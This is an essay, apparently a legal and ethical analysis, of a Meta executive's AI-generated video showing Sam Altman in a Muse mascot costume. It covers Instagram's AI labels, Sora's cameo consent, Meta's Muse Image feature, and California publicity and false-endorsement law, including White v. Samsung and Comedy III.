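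Instagram has since tried to address some of this by labelling whole accounts. It first offered an optional "AI creator" label for people who mostly post AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*. It renamed the label "AI-generated profile" after users complained that they had learned too late that the person they were following didn't exist. According to Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule*, Instagram notifies accounts that it detects without the required label, and undisclosed profiles could lose reach. This penalty is clearer than the one for a single unlabelled video, but the rule is aimed at artificial people and may not cover a page full of AI-generated pictures of a real person.

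### What viewers can conclude from a label

Meta reported that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than 1 trillion times, and users acted on it, for example by clicking to learn more, over 60 million times. They acted on roughly one in every 17,000 displays. The ratio was similar on Facebook, at about one in 15,000, while on Threads, which had far fewer labelled posts, it was about one in 300.

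The trillion displays and the tiny share of clicks don't show how many people noticed or understood the label. Meta counted a view whenever the label appeared on a screen, whether or not anyone read it, and a person who reads "AI info" and understands it has no need to click. But because so few people click, hardly anyone will see the details that Meta puts behind a click, such as the information that AI modified a post. To learn whether labels change what people believe, researchers would have to show people the same posts with and without labels and compare their answers.

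A missing label can also mislead, because people who often see "AI info" on artificial videos may start to assume that a video without it is genuine. How reliable that assumption is depends on the share of artificial videos that get labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 realistic videos in someone's feed are AI-generated, and that 6 of those 20 carry a label. Of the 94 unlabelled videos, 14 are still AI-generated, so a missing label lowers the chance that a video is fake only from 20% to about 15%. If 18 of the 20 carried a label, only 2 of the 82 unlabelled videos would be AI-generated, or about 2%, and a viewer could reasonably be somewhat reassured by a missing label.

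Viewers should infer even less from a missing label on a still image, because nobody has to disclose that an image is AI-generated. Most people who saw the picture of Goth presumably didn't know this. Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and doubt real content. The Oversight Board noted that during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela, some people passed off AI-generated content as real while others dismissed real content as fabricated. Someone who posts a genuine video can't use the lack of a label to prove it's real, since a deceptive video would also lack one.

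The label on Wang's video was useful even though the joke was obvious. It corrected the belief that Altman had filmed the sketch himself, or at least gave viewers good reason to doubt it. One can't expect more from a notice about a video's origin. If Wang added the label when he posted the clip, he did what Instagram asked.

The "AI info" label doesn't distinguish between a scene generated entirely by AI and a real recording in which AI replaced one man's face and clothes, so a viewer of Wang's clip might reasonably wonder whether some of the call was real. The label also doesn't identify who made the video or which tool they used.

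The label also gives viewers no information about permission. Meta requires the same label on videos of an actor who has signed a contract for the use of his face, someone who has refused, and people who don't exist. Wang's clip would have needed the label whether Altman had approved it in writing or asked Wang not to publish it. Some viewers may draw the wrong conclusion about whether he agreed, since a familiar face in a polished video from a large company could easily suggest a friendly arrangement between Meta and OpenAI.

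Permission alone doesn't determine whether a video treats someone fairly. Fairness also depends on things like what the video makes Altman do, who benefits, and whether the mockery has a point. Meta's label is the same for a gentle tease and a vicious one, so pointing to the label would do almost nothing to answer a complaint from Altman.

Instagram could ask anyone who posts a realistic AI video of an identifiable person whether that person agreed to it, and show the answer beside the label. Wang would then have had to say whether Altman had agreed, and Altman could have publicly contradicted him. But Meta would still depend on the poster's word, and the people who ran the Goth account would have had little reason to answer truthfully.

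## Whether Altman's use of Sora amounts to consent

The permission Altman gave on Sora didn't cover Wang's video, which promoted Muse on Instagram. Altman was unusually generous in letting strangers put him in AI-generated videos, but he gave that permission to users of the Sora app, which OpenAI closed six months before Wang's post, and OpenAI's terms limited it to the company's own services. His history with Sora still helps Meta somewhat, because it makes it harder for him to complain about absurd AI videos of himself in general.

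### How a cameo worked

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation and only in the United States and Canada. People used it to generate ten-second videos from a written description and share them in a feed like TikTok's. Its main attraction was the cameo, which let users put themselves and each other into the videos.

To make a cameo, users made one short recording of themselves in the app, with sound. OpenAI explained in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it used the recording to verify their identity and capture their appearance and voice. Users had to follow a series of instructions to prove who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Without this check, anybody could have uploaded footage of Altman and claimed to be him.

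Users then decided who else could use their cameo. When OpenAI extended the feature to pets and invented characters that autumn, the options included "only me", "people I approve", "mutuals" and "everyone", as Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* reports. Users could withdraw access at any time. They could also see and delete any video that contained their cameo, including other people's unpublished drafts.

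People who shared a cameo initially had "almost no control" over what others did with it, according to 9to5Mac. By March 2026, OpenAI had added stricter settings that users could turn on to restrict major changes to their appearance and keep them out of embarrassing situations, according to its post *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI had also renamed cameos "characters" by then. Its launch posts now use the new name, so OpenAI must have edited them after publication, and they may not describe the launch-day rules exactly.

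OpenAI also tried to block videos of public figures who had not made a cameo (*Launching Sora responsibly*, 2025). The block sometimes failed. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without his consent and complained to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. OpenAI called the videos "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards. It still required people to opt in, even though Cranston's face and voice were already widely available online.

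### Altman's open invitation

Altman let anyone on the app use his likeness, which PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025) called perhaps unwise. Dataconomy (2025) reports that within 24 hours of the launch the feed was full of deepfakes, many of them of him. One of the first videos the app showed users was of an endless factory farm of pink pigs, each with a smartphone screen playing short videos. An AI-generated Altman looked into the camera and asked, "Are my piggies enjoying their slop?" "Slop" is a common insult for low-quality AI content, so the joke was that he saw Sora's users as livestock.

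In the fake surveillance video, Altman steals graphics cards, the chips that AI companies buy in huge numbers. Other users showed him stealing content, presumably to mock how AI companies gather training material. All of these videos are ruder about Altman than Wang's, which only made him look silly, because they portray him as a thief or a man who despises his customers.

OpenAI also made Altman look silly in its own advertising. According to PC Gamer, the launch trailer, which OpenAI generated entirely with Sora 2, showed him in a neon-coloured forest and at a race between oversized ducks. A month later, when Sora opened in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam, OpenAI published clips in which his cameo spoke the local languages, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. By then Altman had had time to see what strangers did with his face, and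 his company was still advertising with it. It is unclear whether he ever restricted who could use his cameo.

Altman suggested that the wider reaction to Sora had surprised him. Users had made videos of a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu, and OpenAI responded by giving copyright holders more control. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* reports that when asked about the change, Altman said people had responded differently to "actually seeing the thing" than in theory. He was talking about copyright, so the remark is poor evidence of how he felt about videos of himself. But the point also applies to likenesses. People who agree to appear in AI videos can't know in advance what others will make, so being able to change their minds is an important part of the agreement.

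### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI scheduled the API, which let outside software use Sora, to close on 24 September. It told users in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* that it would permanently delete their Sora data after any final chance to export it.

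Sora may return in some form. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported on such a plan and mentioned "all the great Sam Altman memes" that the app had produced. Negi (2026) writes in *OpenAI May Bring Back Sora Through Hollywood Startup for Professional Filmmakers* that the new version might not be for everyday users. A tool for film professionals might not include a feature like the cameo.

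These dates make it very unlikely that Wang's video used Altman's cameo. Jolly first appeared in public in September, months after the app had closed. Whoever made the clip probably used another tool and some of the many photographs and recordings of Altman available online, rather than anything he gave to Sora.

If the maker of the clip needed only public photographs, then Altman's face was "available" in the same sense as every other famous person's, including Mia Goth's. Meta presumably doesn't want to claim that all of them have consented. To defend the clip, Meta therefore has to argue that Altman's conduct on Sora gave permission that extended to other tools.

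### What the permission covered

People consent to particular things. A patient who agrees to an operation on the left knee has not agreed to one on the right. Someone who consents to the use of their likeness can limit who may use it, with which tool, for what purpose and for how long, and may or may not keep the right to withdraw that consent.

The *Service terms* of OpenAI address several of these limits. People who upload a cameo give OpenAI the right to use it for "operating and promoting" its services. They give other users only a limited right to reproduce and remix the material "solely on the Services", and no rights to use the cameo anywhere else.

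OpenAI last updated these terms on 13 November 2026, after Wang's post, but it didn't add the restriction in response to him. ConductAtlas' *Public Image No Rights Outside Services*, a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, shows the sentence about outside use in a version from 4 October. ConductAtlas first captured the document in May 2026, so its record doesn't show what the wording was when Altman made his cameo in 2025. As OpenAI's chief executive, he may also have had a separate arrangement with the company, though it would be strange if that had given Meta more rights.

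| | Sora users | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone on the app, by Altman's choice | An executive of a competitor |
| Tool | Sora | Unknown, but very probably not Sora |
| Purpose | Making and remixing videos on OpenAI's services | Promoting Muse on Instagram |
| Duration | Until Altman withdrew access or the app closed in April 2026 | Posted in November 2026 |
| Withdrawal | Altman could close his cameo and delete any video | Altman would have to ask Wang to delete it or complain to Meta |

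Wang's first point is his best. Altman opened his cameo to everyone on the app and apparently made no exception for competitors. Suppose Wang had joined Sora in October 2025, generated a clip of Altman dressed as a Meta mascot, and left it on the app. Meta could then have argued quite convincingly that Altman had consented, because he had invited anyone to make such videos and could have seen this one and deleted it. The passage in OpenAI's terms doesn't limit the kinds of jokes users may make on the app, or expressly rule out jokes about other companies' products.

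The actual video differs from that one in several ways. The choice of tool seems minor on its own. If an ordinary user had made a harmless joke about Altman with Google's software because Sora had closed, few people would think the change of software had wronged him. The loss of control is more serious. On Sora, Altman could be generous because he could end the experiment whenever he liked. On Instagram, Wang and Meta decide whether the video stays up. Wang did delete the edited photograph he posted in September, but that was his decision, and Altman could not have deleted it himself.

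The most important difference between the Sora videos and Wang's is their purpose. Even the rudest videos on Sora showed people how well OpenAI's product worked and gave them a reason to try it. Altman benefited from that, and he may well have thought it worth the mockery. Wang's video promoted a competing product, so it gave him no such benefit. The terms reflect this difference, since the only promotional right they create is OpenAI's right to promote its own services.

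A likeness can also be worth money. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a comment in the University of Miami Law Review, notes that Jake Paul advertised himself as the first celebrity to license his name and likeness for a cameo, and that Altman announced plans to make money from cameos. If people can sell the use of their cameo, letting Sora's users play with it for free doesn't mean giving it to every company for marketing.

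OpenAI's terms are relevant because Meta cited Sora as a source of permission, and the terms are good evidence of how far that permission extended. Meta could object that the terms govern OpenAI's users and don't forbid anyone to make a video of Altman with another company's tool. That is correct, but if Wang was relying on something other than the permission Altman gave through Sora, then Altman's use of Sora doesn't justify the video.

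### A better argument for Meta

Meta has a better argument in saying that Altman has no fair complaint about this video than in saying that he licensed it. He ran the company that built Sora, put himself in its advertisements, and set his cameo so that strangers could make him do ridiculous things. He helped teach the public that a fake video of a real executive is an ordinary joke. The furry suit is also affectionate compared with the pig farm. It would look precious for him to object now because the joke came from Meta.

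OpenAI also expected the videos to spread beyond the app. It put visible watermarks on Sora's output at launch and added hidden signals that let it trace a video back to Sora, measures that would have been much less useful if the videos had stayed in the app. People did post Sora clips of Altman on X, whatever the terms permitted. So Altman must have known that AI-generated videos of him would appear on other platforms, where he couldn't simply delete them.

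This argument has some force. Altman invited thousands of strangers to make AI videos of him, so he could hardly object that such videos are humiliating in themselves, or that nobody should make them without asking first. The invitation also makes it more plausible that he would have agreed to Wang's video if Wang had asked, and he might have found it funny.

But Altman's willingness to be laughed at doesn't mean that he is willing to advertise somebody else's product. A comedian who lets the audience insult her on stage can still refuse to let a rival theatre put her face on its posters. The Sora clips that spread to X also advertised Sora, so Altman's tolerance of them doesn't suggest that he would tolerate a clip for Muse. If Wang thought that Altman would enjoy the joke, he could have asked him. Guessing that someone would probably say yes is a weak substitute for asking, particularly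 when the person guessing stands to gain and could get an answer in a few minutes.

Altman may not mind the video. That would make it less troubling, but it wouldn't turn his use of Sora into consent. He could only decide that he didn't mind Wang's video after seeing it, and that decision would be separate from his use of Sora.

### Muse Image and public accounts

Meta had already faced one dispute over inferred permission that year. On 7 July 2026 it introduced Muse Image, an image generator separate from the Muse agent. According to Morgan, in *Why Did Meta Disable Its Deepfake AI Tool?*, one feature let people generate new photorealistic images by referring to public Instagram accounts. Users tagged a public account with the @ symbol in a request to Meta's AI assistant, and the system made new pictures based on that account's posts, according to Torres (2026) in *Meta Kills Instagram AI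 Deepfake Feature After Backlash*. Meta included the owners of public accounts by default, so anyone who objected had to find out about the feature and opt out.

The default drew most of the criticism. SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out and said the system placed an unfair burden on users (The Express Tribune, *SAG-AFTRA urges members to opt out as Meta faces backlash*, 2026). Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the setting "should absolutely be opt-in" (Baeza Garcia, *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026). The talent agency CAA also asked Meta for stronger protection of people's likenesses (Ray, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, 2026). By 11 July, Meta had withdrawn the feature.

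Meta has a stronger argument for consent in Altman's case than in that of these Instagram users. Most of them had only left their accounts public, which means agreeing that strangers may look at their pictures, and many probably didn't know that the feature existed. Altman had deliberately recorded himself for an AI system and chosen to let strangers generate videos of him, on a product that his own company sold. If his conduct doesn't amount to consent to Wang's video, then leaving an account public certainly didn't amount to consent to Muse Image.

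In both cases, though, Meta mistakenly treated permission for one use as permission for another that the person had never considered. A rule requiring people's consent to the particular kind of use would have prevented the Muse Image feature from working by default and would have required Wang to ask Altman.

The withdrawal doesn't prove that Meta accepted such a rule, since companies often drop features simply because they are unpopular. Meta expressed regret, but May (2026), in *Meta's "regret" over its scrapped AI tool is like a burglar apologising*, argues that nothing about the episode suggests it was really a mistake. Still, when Clayton answered The Verge in November, Meta had recently heard at length why many people object to having their consent inferred.

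### *Deepfaking Sam Altman*

Before Wang, the director Adam Bhala Lough had also used a deepfake of Altman, apparently without his agreement. Lough interviews the deepfake, which he calls SamBot, in the documentary *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. Fortune (2026) reports that Lough went to India to have it made, presumably because no American company would take the job. He hired an actor to play Altman and used ChatGPT to generate a script.

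Everything in that account suggests that Altman had not agreed. Lough said that he had been thinking about deepfaking Altman for some time, and that a dispute over the actress Scarlett Johansson gave him "license to do it". OpenAI had released a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers. The company said that a professional voice actor had recorded it, but eventually removed the voice. "He did this to her, so I'm going to do it to him," Lough said. He would not have needed that justification if Altman had given him permission.

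Lough's reasoning resembles Meta's, because both start from something Altman did and conclude that he can't complain about a deepfake of himself. Lough's argument is openly retaliatory, and he doesn't pretend that Altman consented. It is weaker than Meta's in one respect, because Meta can at least cite something Altman chose to do with his own likeness. If OpenAI wronged Johansson, that would be a reason to compensate her or to criticise Altman, but it is hard to see how it would give a third person rights over his face.

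Yet many people would find the film easier to defend than Wang's video. The audience knows from its title that the Altman on screen is a deepfake, and the film is about the technology he sells. Lough told Fortune that he learned almost nothing about Altman but a good deal about AI, and that he was surprised by how attached he became to SamBot. A film like that can have value even if its subject would have refused to take part. Powerful people would escape much scrutiny if documentary makers and satirists always needed their permission.

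Consent is therefore not the only possible justification for using someone's likeness. Wang could claim, like Lough, that he was commenting on a powerful man and his company. The merit of that claim would depend on the video's commentary on OpenAI and on how much of the video was advertising, not on whether Altman had ever used Sora.

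## A rival's face in promotion: publicity rights, endorsement and parody

Under California law, Altman would have a good argument that Wang used his likeness to advertise Muse without his consent. He would have much more trouble showing that the video made viewers think he supports Muse. Meta's best reply would be that the clip is a joke about OpenAI, protected as free speech under the First Amendment.

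California law is the obvious law to apply because both companies have their headquarters there. Published accounts of the video mention no lawsuit or legal threat. Applying the law to the reported facts can show the strengths of each side's case, but not who would win.

### The claim under section 3344

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. California has two versions of it, a statute and a common-law right that judges developed, as the Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* explains. The statute is section 3344 of the California Civil Code. To win under it, Altman would have to show five things:

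1. Wang or Meta acted knowingly.
2. They used his name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness.
3. They used it to advertise or sell goods or services.
4. He had not consented beforehand.
5. The use injured him.

Wang plainly knew whose face was in the video, but it is less clear whether he also had to know that Altman hadn't consented. The statute's provision on employees who appear incidentally in their employer's advertisements links "knowing" to the failure to get consent, so Wang might argue that he honestly believed Altman's use of Sora was consent enough.

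A realistic AI-generated face is very probably a likeness. The statute lists "likeness" separately from "photograph", so the word must cover at least some images that no camera recorded. The hood and face paint would make little difference as long as viewers could recognise Altman. His voice, if the video includes it, would be harder to classify, because the statute protects only a person's actual voice, not imitations, according to the Digital Media Law Project. It isn't clear whether an AI clone made from real recordings would count as his actual voice or as an imitation.

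The parties would probably argue most about whether the video was advertising. Wang's reported purpose was to promote Muse, and the statute covers services as well as goods and doesn't require anyone to have paid for the post. Wang could answer that he was only joking with his followers. Under the statute, a use doesn't need consent merely because it appears in a sponsored medium or near paid advertising, and a court must decide as a question of fact how directly the likeness was connected with the advertising. This rule protects a magazine that prints an actor's picture in an article opposite a car advertisement. It would help Wang much less, because the video showed Altman in the costume of the product's mascot. Internal messages about why Wang made the video would be good evidence of its purpose, but none are public.

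Altman's permission to Sora's users didn't extend to promoting Muse on Instagram. A private message from him agreeing to this video would defeat the claim. The statute doesn't require written consent, but it does require consent before the use, so later approval wouldn't count.

The injury is the least documented element. Altman could ask for the fee Meta would have had to pay him, and his plans to make money from cameos would be some evidence that his likeness has a price. He could also claim that the video drew customers from OpenAI to Muse, but it would be very difficult to show that anyone chose an agent because of it.

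None of the five elements concerns an AI label. Section 3344 doesn't require anyone to have been misled, so a perfectly labelled advertisement can still violate it. The unstated premise in Meta's defence therefore doesn't hold under this part of California law. The label doesn't matter here, and availability helps only if it amounts to prior consent.

### Who would pay, and how much

Altman could sue Wang, Meta or both. The statute exempts the owners and employees of a medium used for advertising unless they knew of the unauthorised use. Its examples are older media such as newspapers, television networks and billboards, but the list isn't exhaustive and Instagram could plausibly qualify. The exemption would do little to help Wang, who posted the video himself. Meta knew about the post when The Verge asked about it, if not before, but it could say it thought Altman had authorised the use.

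News and public affairs uses are also exempt. A news site can show Altman in the suit while reporting on the video, but Wang's post was hardly a news report.

A successful plaintiff receives actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use that the damages don't already include. The plaintiff has to prove only the gross revenue attributable to the use, and the defendant must prove any deductible expenses. Muse is free, so even the gross revenue from one video promoting it might be tiny. A court can add punitive damages. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, and that risk could deter Altman as well as Meta.

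An order to take the video down might help Altman more. Since January 2026, section 3344 has expressly allowed plaintiffs to seek an injunction or a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a court can issue before it decides the case. A defendant ordered to remove a likeness normally has two business days to do it. PolicyRisk's *SB 683* lists the final votes on the bill that made this change as 39–0 in the state Senate and 76–0 in the Assembly. Such an order would give Altman something like the power he had on Sora to delete a video he disliked. But a judge might well hesitate to suppress a joke about a public figure before deciding whether the Constitution protects it.

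### Vanna White and the robot

The common-law right is broader than the statute. A plaintiff must show that the defendant used their identity without consent, appropriated it to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise", and caused injury. The advantage need not come from advertising. An honest mistake about consent is no defence, so Wang could not defend himself by arguing that he thought Sora had settled consent. The common law also protects some aspects of identity that the statute doesn't. The best-known example is an advertisement showing a robot in a wig.

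In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (Goodwin, 1992), the federal appeals court for California and other western states considered a series of magazine advertisements set in the twenty-first century. The joke was that Samsung's products would still be in use after absurd changes in popular culture. One advertisement showed a raw steak that had turned out to be health food. Another, for video recorders, showed a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery beside the game board from the television show *Wheel of Fortune*, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung and its agency called this the "Vanna White" advertisement, after the show's hostess. Other celebrities in the series had agreed to take part for money, but White had not agreed and was not paid.

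White sued under section 3344, the common law and federal trademark law, and the judge rejected all three claims before trial. The appeals court agreed on section 3344, holding that a robot with mechanical features wasn't White's "likeness". It contrasted the robot with a mannequin moulded to her exact features.

However, the court revived her common-law claim. It reasoned that the right protects the commercial value of a celebrity's identity, however an advertiser takes it. If the law banned only certain methods, advertisers would find others. A gown and blonde wig could suggest many women, but turning letters on the set of *Wheel of Fortune* identified her. The court also relied on its earlier decision about a Ford commercial in which a singer imitated Bette Midler's voice. Midler had no claim under section 3344 for the imitation, but she did have one at common law. If Wang's video contains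 a cloned voice, Altman could make the same argument and avoid the dispute about what "voice" means in the statute.

One of the three judges, Alarcon, dissented on this point. He could find no California court that had protected an identity when no name or likeness was used. He also thought the majority had confused White with her job, because the features viewers recognised belonged to the role of game-show hostess, which someone else could play.

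Judge Kozinski, joined by two colleagues, dissented when the full court declined to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1993). He complained that it was "now a tort for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity". He argued that nobody would have thought of White without the game board, and that with it, even a monkey in a wig would have brought her to mind, so the majority had given her a right over "what she does for a living". He thought this would impoverish everyone else, because new work nearly always borrows from old work. Copyright and patents have limits for that reason, but he saw no comparable limits on the right the majority had created, not even an exception for parody.

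The majority decided only that a jury should hear White's claims. It didn't hold that she had won them.

Samsung put White's costume on a robot. Its advertisement and Wang's both used a well-known person without permission in a joke that promoted a piece of technology. But Wang's video shows Altman's own face, so it is closer to the moulded mannequin than to the robot. Altman could therefore use the statute, which White couldn't, and wouldn't need the broad common-law rule that Kozinski attacked. Much of the dissent wouldn't help Meta either, because Kozinski stressed that Samsung hadn't used White's likeness at all and that the joke would have failed if it had.

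Meta would have two advantages that Samsung lacked. First, Samsung's page was clearly a magazine advertisement for a product, whereas Wang posts often and this post looked like the other jokes on his account. Second, Wang was joking about a competitor, so he has a much better claim that his post was commentary. Samsung had no particular reason to comment on White, whose only connection with video recorders was that she appeared on television.

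### Whether viewers would think Altman supports Muse

False endorsement is a separate claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, and covers false impressions that a person supports a product. White had to show that consumers were likely to be confused about whether she endorsed Samsung's recorders. The court assessed this with eight factors from an ordinary trademark case, treating her persona as if it were a trademark.

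| Factor | White's case, as Goodwin assessed it | Wang's video |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark (the person's fame) | Strong | Strong among people who follow AI |
| Relation between the person's fame and the product | Close: television and video recorders | Very close: both companies sell AI agents |
| Similarity | Ambiguous: the details suggested White, but the figure was a robot | High: a realistic face, though in an absurd costume |
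| Actual confusion | No evidence | No reported evidence |
| Marketing channels | Favoured White, who often appeared in magazines | Fairly favourable: AI videos of Altman had already spread on social media |
| Care that buyers take | Low | Probably low for a free app, higher before sharing card details |
| Intent to confuse | A jury could infer it from the series | Little sign of it, and the post carried an AI label |
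| Expansion into new products | Not relevant | Not relevant: the companies already compete |

The court decided that a jury could find for White on these factors. Altman would do at least as well on several of them, and might even come out ahead if the factors were simply counted. But the second factor is misleading in his case. Fame in a related field usually makes an endorsement more believable, as when a racing driver recommends tyres. Altman is famous for running a company that competes with Meta, so the people who know most about him have the best reason to doubt that he would recommend Muse. People who have never heard of him wouldn't care whether he did. The viewers most likely to be confused are those who recognise Altman as important in AI but don't know or remember which company he runs, and even they would see OpenAI's name in the caption.

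The court didn't think an obvious joke ruled out confusion. Another advertisement in Samsung's series showed the talk-show host Morton Downey Jr. as a future presidential candidate. Readers could see that this was a spoof and still assume, correctly, that Samsung had paid him. They might then have assumed that Samsung had paid White too. The court emphasised the unusual fact of Downey's payment when it sent her claim to a jury.

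Wang's campaign mixed jokes with real partnerships in a somewhat similar way. But nobody has reported that he paid any celebrity to appear in his memes, so his followers had less reason than Samsung's readers to expect a paid appearance.

Altman's more promising argument would be that viewers might think he had approved the video. Section 43(a) now covers confusion about a person's "approval" as well as their sponsorship. A chief executive might agree to appear in a competitor's sketch as a good sport without recommending the competitor's product. A viewer who believed Altman had really appeared in this one would naturally assume he had approved it.

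Meta's label would finally be useful here, but it wouldn't remove all the confusion, since Altman could have approved an AI-generated video too. Still, this is probably the weakest of his three claims. Alarcon would have required White to prove that Samsung actually deceived a significant part of the public before she could recover damages, and Altman has no known evidence of such deception.

### Parody and the protection of advertising

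Public figures can't use the right of publicity to suppress every portrayal they dislike. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (Mosk, 2001), California's Supreme Court considered where the limit lies. The artist Gary Saderup had drawn the comedy trio the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on T-shirts and prints without permission from the company that owned their rights. All three were dead, so the case fell under a parallel statute for deceased celebrities, but the court's reasoning about free speech is also relevant to claims by living people.

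The court asked whether Saderup's work was "transformative", an idea it borrowed from copyright law. A transformative work adds significant creative elements, so that it expresses something other than the celebrity's likeness. The court also asked whether the likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of the work. In a close case, a court can ask whether the work's economic value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the Constitution will generally protect the work, though a work that does get its value mainly from that fame may still be transformative.

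Saderup lost because he drew a skilful but conventional portrait. The judgment cost him his $75,000 in profits and $150,000 in attorney's fees. The court didn't object to his making money, and it said quality was irrelevant, since vulgar mockery deserves as much protection as subtle criticism. It thought Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe might well qualify for protection because they comment on celebrity itself. It also approved of a federal decision protecting trading cards that caricatured baseball players. The court called the right of publicity "essentially an economic right" that gives celebrities no power to censor disagreeable portrayals.

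Wang's video does fairly well on this test. Altman's face is a literal copy, but the costume, the mascot and the imaginary meeting place it in a scene with a point of its own. The video is much closer to the trading cards than to Saderup's T-shirts. The question about economic value is less favourable to Wang, because hardly anyone would have watched an unknown man join the call in the same suit. But most satire of famous people depends on their fame, and the court didn't make that question decisive.

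The court developed this test for Saderup's T-shirts, which didn't advertise any other product. The Constitution gives less protection to commercial speech, which roughly means advertising, and none to advertising that is false or misleading. The court observed that the right of publicity "may often trump" an advertiser's wish to use celebrities. So if a judge classified Wang's post as an advertisement, Meta might be liable even if the post was transformative.

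Samsung had also argued that its robot was a parody, citing the Supreme Court decision that protected *Hustler* magazine's fake advertisement mocking the preacher Jerry Falwell. Goodwin distinguished parodies made for fun from knock-offs made for profit. He wrote that Samsung's page was a real advertisement, and that its spoof of White was "subservient and only tangentially related" to the message that people should buy Samsung's recorders.

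The distinction is less clear than that phrase suggests. Alarcon pointed out that *Hustler* had mocked Falwell to sell magazines. Kozinski asked how Samsung's joke differed from a sketch on *Saturday Night Live*, a comedy programme that uses famous people to attract viewers and sell advertising time. He doubted that even a right of publicity limited to names and likenesses could survive without an exception for parody. He also criticised the majority for skipping the Supreme Court's test for restrictions on honest commercial speech, which requires a restriction to serve a substantial public interest, advance it directly and be no broader than necessary.

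Kozinski is right that comedy and commerce often go together. But people watch *Saturday Night Live* for the sketches, so a celebrity's likeness is part of what the programme offers its audience. Samsung used a joke about White to sell something else. This difference seems worth preserving, because without it any company could put any famous person in its advertisements as long as the advertisements were funny.

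Altman would have a better case against Wang's video than against the documentary *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, even though Wang's deepfake lasts only a few seconds and mocks him more gently. The documentary's deepfake, SamBot, is a much larger part of the work. According to Fortune, it begs the director not to destroy it, forms a relationship with the director's son and asks whether the lawyers consulted for the film would represent it. The film is a commercial product, but it would have a strong free-speech defence because it examines AI and isn't an advertisement for somebody else's software.

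### The target of the joke

Wang's free-speech defence therefore depends a good deal on whether he was commenting on Altman and OpenAI or using Altman's fame to sell Muse. One test is to replace Altman with someone equally famous. If the singer Adam Levine had joined the call in the Jolly suit, the caption about OpenAI's product strategy would have made no sense, so Altman wasn't there only to attract attention. White wasn't interchangeable with other celebrities in Samsung's joke either, but the joke was about how long Samsung's recorders would last and didn't criticise her.

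Whether the video criticizes OpenAI depends on how one reads it. If the joke is that OpenAI copied Muse, the video has a definite target, and it makes sense to put the head of OpenAI in the costume. If the video is only a general boast about Muse's success, Altman appears mainly as a defeated competitor, and there is less for the First Amendment to protect. The edited photograph that Wang posted and deleted in September fits the second reading better. NDTV took its joke to be that Muse could bring even AI rivals together, which compliments Muse but involves almost no comment on Altman or Amodei.

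Even on the sharper reading, the satire is also advertising, because the suggestion that OpenAI copies Meta implies that Muse is the original. This makes the video harder to classify than Samsung's ad, in which the court could call the spoof a minor part of the message.

Companies need some freedom to talk about competitors in their advertisements, because customers benefit from comparisons. Alarcon worried that the *White* decision would let Coca-Cola sue Pepsi for showing a Coke bottle in a televised taste test. Meta could argue that Altman stands for OpenAI much as the bottle stands for Coca-Cola.

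The comparison works better for OpenAI's name and products than for Altman's face, because a person, unlike a bottle, has an interest in not being made to perform in someone's advertisement. Wang could also have made the joke by covering OpenAI's own agent characters in Jolly's fur or by drawing Altman as a cartoon. Either would have raised fewer objections, even if some legal risk remained. A court that asked whether the law restricted more speech than necessary could consider these alternatives. Meta would answer that satire of a powerful person is weaker if it can't show the person, and that judges shouldn't decide how a joke is made.

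Both arguments are respectable, and the result would depend largely on which judge's approach the court followed. Altman's publicity claims would probably reach a jury under Goodwin's approach, because the video promoted Muse and used his actual likeness. Kozinski would protect a joke with a real target even if it was also an advertisement. Goodwin's approach seems to fit better here, because the post was one of hundreds promoting the same product. But if Wang had posted the same video without Jolly or any other reference to Muse, his case would be clearly stronger.

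### Newer laws on digital replicas

Section 3344 predates deepfakes. Legislators have since written laws specifically about "digital replicas", which are realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance, but those in force add little to Altman's legal position.

California's main rule on digital replicas covers deceased people. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session amended the statute for deceased celebrities to include recordings in which the person didn't actually perform. That description closely fits Wang's video, but Altman is alive. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a reference guide to state laws, also places California's digital replica revision in the statute for deceased people.

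California's statute for living people, section 3344, currently has no clause on digital replicas, although the law firm Hunton reports in the full headline of *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* that the 2025 amendment extended liability to them. The discrepancy probably arose because the bill contained an alternative version of section 3344 that would take effect only if another bill, SB 11, also became law, according to the digest published by CalMatters. The current text comes from the bill's ordinary version, as the citation in *§ 3344* (2026) shows. This probably makes little difference to Altman, because a realistic deepfake of his face should count as a likeness anyway. An express clause would mainly have helped with a cloned voice.

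Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated "synthetic performers" in advertisements. This requirement would not cover Wang's video even if New York law applied, because his joke depended on viewers recognising Altman, and the law defines a synthetic performer as one whom viewers can't recognise as any identifiable real performer.

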